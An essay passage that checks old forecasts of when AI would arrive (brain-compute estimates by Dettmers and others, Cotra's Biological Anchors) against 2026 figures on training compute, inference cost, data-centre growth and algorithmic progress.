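Yudkowsky was right that the brain's speed alone can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. By the early 2000s, Moravec recalls, several supercomputers had passed his earlier estimate of that speed, 10¹³ operations per second, but AI remained weak for years afterwards. Yudkowsky also seems to have been right that 2050 was too late an estimate. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that most serious estimates for AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early, which it did, or researchers would find something better before the 2050s.

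Yudkowsky's doubts about using computing power as a guide to AI progress have held up less well. Astral Codex Ten found that AI had improved since 2020 mainly because companies built giant data centres, and that better algorithms multiplied the effect of that computing by a measurable amount. Cotra's date was too late mainly because she set that multiplier too low. No new approach had replaced deep learning, and AI had not levelled off near GPT-4. Developers changed the design and let models compute for longer before answering, so nobody ran exactly the experiment Yudkowsky described. But he had expected small changes like these to throw off Cotra's calculation, and most of the trends continued.

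In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu suggests that each method makes good use of extra computing only up to a point, after which a newer method continues the improvement. This would explain how methods can matter so much without disrupting the trend. It also fits Christiano's chess results, in which old software could not reach modern standards on any realistic hardware. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked why performance should follow the same curve across very different algorithms. Xu's account does not guarantee that it will, because researchers have to keep finding the next method in time.

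Karnofsky's argument has held up better as a case against AI arriving late than as a case against it arriving early. The crude method worked well enough to make long delays look less likely. He also thought it hard to defend a probability above 50 per cent that AI would arrive by 2036, because he judged that too many uncertain developments would have to happen within 15 years. The cost of the crude method cannot justify that cap, since someone may find a cheaper method.

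## How much computing capable AI turned out to need

The high estimates of the brain's computing power were a poor guide to what AI needs. Developers train and run the capable models of 2026 with far less computing than Dettmers or Hameroff attributed to a single brain.

### What developers used to train their models

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table gives several of Epoch's estimates, and the last row gives Anthropic's statement about its Claude models.

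| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Approximate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Developer's statement |

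Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Most companies keep their training compute secret, so some of these figures are indirect. For several models, Epoch AI used other models with known totals to work out how test scores rise with training compute, then estimated the undisclosed totals from the models' scores. When it tested this method on models whose totals it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error matters little here, since the brain estimates differ by factors of millions.

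In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes.

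"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the post, thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. He used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for the first Fable 5 model and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger successor. Other companies may also need more computing for the same result. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

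Training with more computing power does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. So 10²⁶ FLOP is roughly what some good models took, and a less skilled developer could use more computing power and still produce a worse model.

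### The same total in brain time

Dividing 10²⁶ FLOP by an estimate of the brain's speed gives the time a brain would take to do that much computing. The table also shows how much computing a brain would have done by age 30, after about 10⁹ seconds.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | Total by age 30 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central figure | 3,200 years | 10²⁴ |
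| 10¹⁷, top of his mechanistic range | 32 years | 10²⁶ |
| 10²¹, Dettmers | 28 hours | 10³⁰ |
| 10²⁷, Hameroff | A tenth of a second | 10³⁶ |
| 10²⁸, the highest total for microtubules | A hundredth of a second | 10³⁷ |

By Dettmers's estimate, a baby's brain does as much computing by its second day as was used to train most of the Claude models of 2026. A 30-year-old's brain has done 10,000 times as much. If AI needed anywhere near that much computing to learn what an educated adult knows, these models would have learned almost nothing.

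The total covers only the final training run, which is all that Epoch AI counts as training compute. Developers also run many experiments to decide how to train a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 when these are included, although its final run was smaller. If a model's experiments took a hundred times as much computing as its final run, the total would be about 10²⁸ FLOP. A brain as fast as Dettmers estimated would still do that much computing in only 116 days, and one as fast as Hameroff estimated would do it in ten seconds.

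A more serious objection is that language models learn from text that people wrote, and the training total leaves out the computing those people's brains did to produce it. A model that had to discover what that text contains for itself might need vastly more computing. Evolution gave people a head start too, by shaping their brains before birth. But the compute-ceiling argument is about the computing that AI developers must supply, and they do not have to supply the computing that went into text that already exists.

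The conversion does not show that the low estimates of the brain's computing power are right, but it does show that people who used them left out the computing needed for training. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10²⁴ operations, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train needs a hundred times as much computing to learn as a person does. A machine that only matched the brain's speed on this estimate could not have trained such a model in any useful time. When Bostrom used the brain's speed to date the arrival of the hardware, he was counting hardware that could run a mind, and training one took more computing.

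### How much computing a model uses when it runs

Dettmers and Hameroff estimated speeds, so the more direct comparison is with the speed of a trained model when it is running. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a good substitute because they are only a few months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026.

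Many current models use only a small part of themselves at a time. Their designers divide much of the network into parts called experts, and the model sends each token through a few of these. The parameters that a model uses for a given token are its active parameters. Each one takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

running speed (FLOP/s) ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

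According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that four AMD accelerators ran this model at 88.63 tokens per second for one user:

2 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 88.63 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is about 430 times below Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and more than 400 million times below Dettmers's minimum.

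A single small model could understate how much computing AI needs, so the next table adds more demanding cases. The larger DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. For both, the table assumes a speed of 939 tokens per second, the fastest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. A much smaller model probably reached that speed, and the larger ones would normally run far more slowly.

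| Case | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash writing for one user | 89 | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| V4-Flash writing for 64 users at once | 1,327 | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| V4-Flash reading long texts for 16 users | 10,263 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| V4-Pro at the record speed | 939 | 9.2 × 10¹³ |
| Claude Opus 4, on Nesov's guess, at the record speed | 939 | 8.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Even the last case needs less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is less than a millionth of Dettmers's estimate. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Including that work would raise the figures, but by far less than a factor of a million.

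Capable AI can also run at lower speeds than these. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model with at most 16 billion active parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, before the later stages of training, it performs as well as V4-Pro. DeepSeek had therefore cut the arithmetic per token by at least two-thirds within months, for similar results.

A model can be compared with a brain by memory as well as by computing speed. A brain has between 60 and 600 times as many synapses as V4-Pro has parameters. If each synapse stores about as much as a parameter, the model also works with far less memory than a brain.

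### What these models can do

A small computing requirement is strong evidence against these arguments only if the models are capable. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers with almost the same formula. A computer can find the determinant quickly even for a large grid, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

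Two months earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but no one had written out every step precisely enough for a program to verify it. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) says that dozens of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) produced the computer-checked proof in 11 days under one researcher.

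A rough calculation shows how little computing this was compared with the high estimates of the brain's computing power. If 100 agents worked without a break and each used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than any case in the table above, they would perform about 10²³ operations in 11 days. A brain with the computing power Dettmers estimated would do that in about a minute and a half. If the true total was a hundred times higher, the brain would need less than three hours.

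In August 2026, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Six per cent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a person around 12 hours.

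Nobody has published how much computing was used to train the models behind the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and it may be well above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if it was 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next larger model, that would equal only about 17 days of computing by a human brain, by Dettmers's estimate of the brain's speed.

### What they still lack

Models learn from far more text than people do. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4 was trained on about 60 tokens of text for each active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The published figures for Llama 3.1-405B imply about 16 trillion. Someone who listened to 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.6 billion words by the age of 30. Even though tokens are shorter than words, the models need thousands of times as much language as a person could hear. People also learn from sight and touch, so this comparison overstates the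 difference, but a child who has heard only a few million words can already hold a conversation.

A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to work from, and the DeepSeek-V4 models can handle about a million tokens at once. But this doesn't change the model's parameters. Unlike a person, who keeps what they learn during a month in a new job, the model starts its next task without what it learned unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again.

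AI is also weaker at physical work. It can do some demanding physical tasks, such as driving taxis in several cities. But Moravec expected robots that clean the bathroom and cook dinner by 2010, and these are still not ordinary household machines. A single modern AI chip is roughly a million times as fast as the computer he first thought such a robot would need. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) named software and science as areas where AI agents were doing valuable work.

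The models are also not reliable at everything people do on a computer. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 matched a human professional 41.3 per cent of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects.

### Why the high estimates could still be true of brains

None of this shows how much computing a brain does. Dettmers's figure may be wrong for the reasons Byrnes gave, but a language model's success is not evidence against it, because a brain might perform 10²¹ operations a second and still be very inefficient at proving theorems.

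The compute-ceiling argument also assumes that a machine must do about as much computing as the brain to get the same results. That assumption has proved false for a wide range of intellectual work, which AI can now do without 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the brain does run at that rate, AI does some of the same work with less than a millionth of the computing. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the high estimates were wrong.

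Someone who accepts the high estimates can reasonably answer that today's AI does not do everything a brain does, and that the missing abilities may be the ones that need the most computing. Formal proof may be a task that evolution did not shape brains to do, like long multiplication in Carlsmith's example. In Dettmers's model, the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, did almost all of the computing. If he was right, proving theorems tests only a small part of the computing he estimated.

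The most interesting support for the defence is that people may need so few examples to learn because their brains do much more computing on each one. On Dettmers's estimate, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations for every word in the 30 years of listening described above, while a model with 450 billion active parameters performs about 2.7 × 10¹² for each token in training.

But even at a low estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would perform about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per word, over 200 times as many as the model. So if learning from few examples does take a lot of computing, that still does not favour an estimate of 10²¹ over one of 10¹⁵. The brain could also need fewer examples because it has a better learning method, or because of what evolution built into it. Nobody has yet shown which of these explanations is right.

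Dettmers used a similar defence in 2015, when he dismissed image-recognition programs because they could name a plant but not tell how much water it needed. Models can now answer many such questions from a photograph, though their information about how a leaf feels comes only from descriptions. The remaining abilities may need more computing power, but since the list of what AI cannot do will keep changing, a sceptic should say which ability needs 10²¹ FLOP/s and why.

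The defence also removes most of the reassurance that people drew from the high estimates. An AI system that cannot cook or learn a trade in a month can still do mathematical research and write software, and Loeb conceded that even networks of very simple neurons might make whole professions obsolete. Dettmers's dates, which have not yet passed, were for machines that match people in full. But anyone who relied on them to rule out powerful AI before the 2050s would have been unprepared for the systems of 2026.

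## How fast usable computing grew

Anyone who uses the brain to estimate when computers will be powerful enough for AI has to predict how fast computing will grow as well as how much of it AI needs. Dettmers worried that computers would improve slowly, and that assumption alone moved his estimate for brain-level computing from 2053 to 2078. He was partly right about the supercomputers he studied, but AI developers spent far more on computing every year and learned to get more out of each operation.

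### The rates behind the growth

For AI, the quantity that matters is effective compute, which is the physical computing in a training run multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same result with fewer operations. Four rates multiply to give the growth of effective compute:

yearly growth = performance per dollar × spending × length of training runs × algorithmic progress

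Suppose that over one year, computing per dollar grows 1.4 times, a developer spends 2.5 times as much on a training run of the same length, and better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 1.4 × 2.5 × 3, or 10.5.

These numbers are close to recent estimates, which put the yearly improvement in performance per dollar at 35 to 60 per cent and the yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs at about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing models threefold each year. Its examples include DeepSeek's improvements to how a network is divided into experts, and DeepSeek's training of models to predict several tokens at once. Astral Codex Ten puts growth from 2020 to 2025 at 3.6-fold a year for physical computing and 3.0-fold for algorithms. Multiplied together using the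 unrounded figures, these give 10.7-fold a year, so effective compute doubled about every three and a half months.

Longer training runs contribute least in the long term. A company that trains a model for six months instead of three doubles the computing used, but it cannot keep lengthening its runs, because newer chips and methods would make the model outdated before it was finished.

A forecast based only on chips therefore covers one of the smaller factors. If performance per dollar had stopped improving, the other factors would still have raised effective compute about sevenfold a year, for as long as companies could keep raising their budgets. Budgets have kept rising so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing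 about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

### Forecasts that chips would stop improving

Dettmers thought chip progress might slow when electrons began leaking between circuits, in 2016 or 2017, and again around 2025. Chips kept improving past both dates. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it supplies to Google. According to Epoch AI, these had as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip introduced in 2022, so each was equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Shipments rose by 65 per cent from the previous quarter, but the total computing they supplied doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

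Some of this improvement comes from larger chips and from designs suited to the simple arithmetic that AI uses, rather than from smaller transistors, so someone who defines Moore's law strictly can say that it has slowed. Prices partly support that view. In 2015 Grace assumed that computing became ten times cheaper every four years, or 78 per cent more performance per dollar each year. The recent estimates of 35 to 60 per cent are well below that and close to the 47 per cent implied by Dettmers's middle case, in which computing power doubled every 1.8 years.

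One forecast of a slowdown was correct. Dettmers listed among his sources an interview titled *Why there will be no exascale computing before 2020*. An exascale computer performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Tianhe-2 had reached 3.4 × 10¹⁶ in 2013, and if the fastest machines had kept doubling in speed every 15 months, one would have reached exascale in 2019. The American computer Frontier became the first exascale machine on the official ranking in 2022.

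In November 2015 TOP500 (2015), which compiles that ranking, had already reported a "noticeable slowdown" compared with the long-term trend, after the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers rose from 309 to 420 petaflop/s in a year (1 petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). By November 2026 the total was 19,570 petaflop/s, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), so it had doubled about every two years. It grew by only 4.4 per cent in the last six months.

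### Growth on Dettmers's own benchmark

Dettmers measured supercomputers with the HPCG test, which solves a huge set of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. The computer fetches many numbers from memory but does only a few operations with each, so its processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

The record he used was already a year old when he wrote. *HPCG* (2014) lists Tianhe-2 at 0.58 petaflop/s in June of that year. The machine was still first in HPCG's ranking of June 2016, when it reached 1.1 per cent of its top speed on the test. In June 2026 a new Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, took first place with 22 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and it still held the record in November. Its speed was 38 times that of Tianhe-2, or a little over five doublings. The doubling time depends on the starting date.

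| Starting point | Speed (petaflop/s) | Doubling time up to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014, the result Dettmers used | 0.58 | 2.3 years |
| July 2015, when he wrote | 0.58 | 2.1 years |
| June 2016, when Tianhe-2 still led | 0.58 | 1.9 years |
| November 2020, Japan's Fugaku | 16 | 12 years |

Measured from 2014 or 2015, growth on this benchmark was slower than Dettmers's middle case of 1.8 years but faster than his slow case of three years. Nearly all of that growth came before 2021. Fugaku's 2020 score still ranked third in 2026, and the record has risen by less than 40 per cent since 2020. Dettmers was, if anything, too optimistic about this benchmark over the last six years.

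LineShine's HPCG speed would have to double almost 16 more times to reach his estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. At 2.1 to 2.3 years per doubling, a supercomputer would reach that speed in about 2060, between his dates of 2053 and 2078. His forecast would look rather good if HPCG speed were the right measure of the computing available for AI.

### When AI clusters reached 10²¹ operations a second

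Supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 decimal digits. AI developers use different machines, and much of their arithmetic uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Neural networks can tolerate this low precision because they add up very many small contributions, whose rounding errors tend to cancel out. Chips can handle many more short numbers at once than long ones.

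Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. The table converts Epoch's estimates for some of the record holders into operations a second.

| Date | Largest AI data centre | H100-equivalents | 8-bit operations per second | 16-bit operations per second |
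|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 6.8 × 10²⁰ |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

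No data centre had passed 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second by the end of 2025, although the largest came close. One did in about March 2026. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024.

The July figure for Colossus 2 was a projection when Epoch AI published it, but a later comparison supports it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Chinese data centre at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. That makes Colossus 2 equivalent to 1.08 to 1.25 million H100s, enough to exceed 10²¹ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic as well.

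Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of these top speeds, so Colossus 2 would perform between 0.7 and 1.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second in practice. The hardware seems to have reached Dettmers's figure, but it is less clear that anyone has trained a model at that speed.

Announcements of a computer's speed can mislead unless they state how many bits each number has. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) described a planned machine that would perform 10²¹ operations a second. That was its speed with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. With the 8-bit numbers that Huawei recommended for training, it would reach about half that speed, 5.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

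Dettmers's earliest date for a computer of this speed was 2037. His worry about electricity was exaggerated by an even larger margin. At the efficiency of Tianhe-2 on HPCG, the computer would have drawn about 44 terawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the chips and related equipment at Horinger draw 170 megawatts. Scaled up to reach Dettmers's figure in 8-bit arithmetic, the site would draw 1.1 gigawatts, roughly 40,000 times less, even without Nvidia's more advanced chips.

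### Why the two measures differ by a factor of 100,000

LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on HPCG, while Colossus 2 can perform about 2.3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. Other tests of LineShine show where most of that difference comes from. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports a speed of 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on LINPACK, the test used for the main ranking. That is a hundred times LineShine's HPCG speed. Both tests use 64-bit numbers, but LINPACK reuses each number many times once the processor has fetched it. On a version of LINPACK that does much of the work with shorter numbers, LineShine reaches 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 3.6 times faster again.

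The remaining factor of about 290 separates LineShine from Colossus 2. Part of it comes from still shorter numbers and from chips designed for AI, which LineShine lacks because American export controls kept its builders from buying them. The rest comes from money. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to demand from AI data centres, which absorb the new hardware. 翁 reports that companies have deployed AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s worldwide. At top speed these could perform 3 × 10²² 8-bit operations a second, about 30 times Dettmers's estimate for one brain.

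Dettmers preferred HPCG because he expected slow memory and networks to hold deep learning back. But training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and, like LINPACK, it uses each number many times. Engineers also built faster connections between chips once there was enough money in AI to pay for them.

Low-precision speed is the better measure even for Dettmers's own model of the brain, because it treats each neuron as a small convolutional network, and AI chips are good at that kind of arithmetic. The low precision seems unlikely to matter much, even if a neuron needs more precise numbers than an artificial network does, because signals in the brain are noisy and Dettmers described a neuron's firing as partly random.

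So his forecast of slow growth was about right for the machines that scientists use to simulate the weather and nuclear weapons, but badly wrong for the machines that companies use to train AI. In 2015 nobody had built anything like the AI machines at this scale. Extrapolating from the scientific machines was natural, but it assumed that buyers would keep wanting the same sort of computer and spending about as much on it.

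### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 is the best-documented attempt to forecast all these rates together. Cotra thought developers would eventually have enough computing to produce transformative AI, and she tried to work out when they could afford it. Because she stated her assumptions separately, readers can see which of them made her median date, in the early 2050s, too late.

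She began with the computing needed to train such an AI using the methods of 2020, when GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP. For the requirement she used several biological anchors:

- **Evolution.** This anchor counts all the computing done by the nervous systems of the animals in the history that led to human beings. Astral Codex Ten gives it as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and notes that the calculation ignores every animal except nematode worms, because the others add almost nothing to the total.
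- **A lifetime.** A much lower anchor is the computing that one brain does between birth and adulthood.
- **The genome.** Another anchor is a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes of information.
- **A neural network the size of the brain.** Cotra gave this most weight. It assumes a model that runs about as fast as a brain and learns by the methods that developers already use.

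The cost of training the brain-sized network depends on its time horizon, meaning how long the model has to work before it finds out whether it did well. Someone can judge a guess at the next word immediately, but a business plan may take months to succeed or fail. The requirement is roughly

training compute = running speed × time horizon × number of training examples

With the other terms fixed, a horizon of one day requires 86,400 times as much computation as a horizon of one second. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, then took a weighted average over all the anchors. Finally, she projected how fast changes in algorithms, prices and spending would close the gap between the computation required and the computation available.

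The choice of anchors, which Yudkowsky and others criticised as arbitrary, made little difference to the forecast date because the highest and lowest largely cancelled each other out. Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The shortest horizon was too short, since by early 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people a few seconds but was not transformative. The longest, measured in years, also seems too long, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that an AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to speed up AI research substantially.

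### Where the forecast went wrong

Cotra's 2020 projections of spending and the price of computing were close to what happened, even though she made them before companies had started building giant data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was to estimate algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year, when the measured rate was 200 per cent.

According to Astral Codex Ten, these assumptions imply that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The expected 3.6 combines a factor of 1.3 for algorithms with 2.8 for physical computing. Measured physical computing grew 3.6-fold a year, which matches the expected total only by coincidence. The gap between GPT-3 and the AI she was trying to forecast was about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The next table shows how long it takes to close that gap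 at constant rates, correcting one assumption at a time.

| Rates used | Physical computing, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in 2020 | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only physical computing corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

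Counting from 2020, the expected rates give 2042 and the measured rates give 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she expected spending growth to slow and because she spread the requirement over a wide range of values. But in this simple version, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years between the forecasts.

Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who worked at OpenAI. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the best system of 2012, on a standard set of photographs. The newest classifier needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. The computing needed to reach AlexNet's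 accuracy therefore halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose by roughly 70 per cent a year.

Cotra then lowered this rate to 30 per cent. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score because they can aim at it directly. They could not aim directly at transformative AI because nobody had built it, and it might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected some readers to prefer a higher rate.

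Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but even the study's unadjusted rate would have given growth of about 4.7-fold a year in effective compute, less than half the real figure. The study was a poor guide because it measured progress toward a fixed target, AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 that accuracy was easy to reach, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reach it with less computing. They were working on harder problems, and a method that makes a hard problem solvable may do little to reduce the computing needed for an easy one. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Christiano's chess comparison shows a similar pattern, since better software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015 than for reaching that of 1995.

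Some readers noticed the problem early. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. He added that its forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. His main objection turned out not to matter much, but this secondary point identified the largest error. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also pointed out that she had used single values for rates she should have treated as uncertain. As a result, her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

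### Rerunning the model with measured rates

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a related model in which AI could speed up AI research. It gave a date in the early 2040s. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030.

The measured growth rates account for only part of that change. Crox's recalculation used slightly different figures, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original version of the model. The faster growth moved the projected date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then also reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², based on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes a fixed gap in effective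 compute between doing 1 per cent of tasks and doing all of them, so the estimate for full automation falls if existing systems can already do more tasks.

With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2035. Two of them assume that growth in computing slows. The 2.5 per cent figure is a judgement that is much harder to check than the growth rates, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible.

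Neither date has arrived, so the corrected model is still untested. Astral Codex Ten finds it encouraging that 2030 agrees with what forecasters now expect, but forecasters could all be wrong in the same way. The comparison of growth rates is stronger evidence because it checks a forecast against measurements. It shows that even a careful person who believed in the power of computing and foresaw the spending on data centres could underestimate the annual growth of effective compute by a factor of three, which compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years.

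### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The measured rate has since risen again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year. AI tests usually become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted the results of many tests to a single scale of ability, which let them compare models with no test in common. They then estimated how fast the computing needed for a given level of ability fell. This avoids the fixed target that made the image study misleading.

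| Estimate | Gain per year | Computing needed halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3× | 32 months |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 3× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 5 months |

The difference between the last two rows is less certain than it may look. Over six years, threefold progress a year multiplies effective compute by about 700, and sixfold progress by about 47,000. Anyone forecasting a date with one of these rates should probably try the other too.

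Kaplan's December 2026 post supports the higher end. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate the computing used to train a model will underestimate how much its methods contributed to its abilities.

Known training runs support this too. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-4 in 2023, a leading model of late 2026 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Grok 4 was on that trend in 2025, but most of the Claude models of 2026, including some of the best, took less than a twentieth of the late-2026 figure. Astral Codex Ten therefore gives too little weight to better methods when it says that AI has improved since 2020 mainly because of giant data centres. Even by its own figures, algorithms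 contributed nearly as much each year as physical computing did.

Methods might have improved more slowly without the data centres. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and large experiments need many chips. Kaplan, who emphasises algorithms, still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods also work only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs better than older designs at present sizes but worse at small ones, so a researcher with a 2012 budget might have tried it and concluded that the older designs were better.

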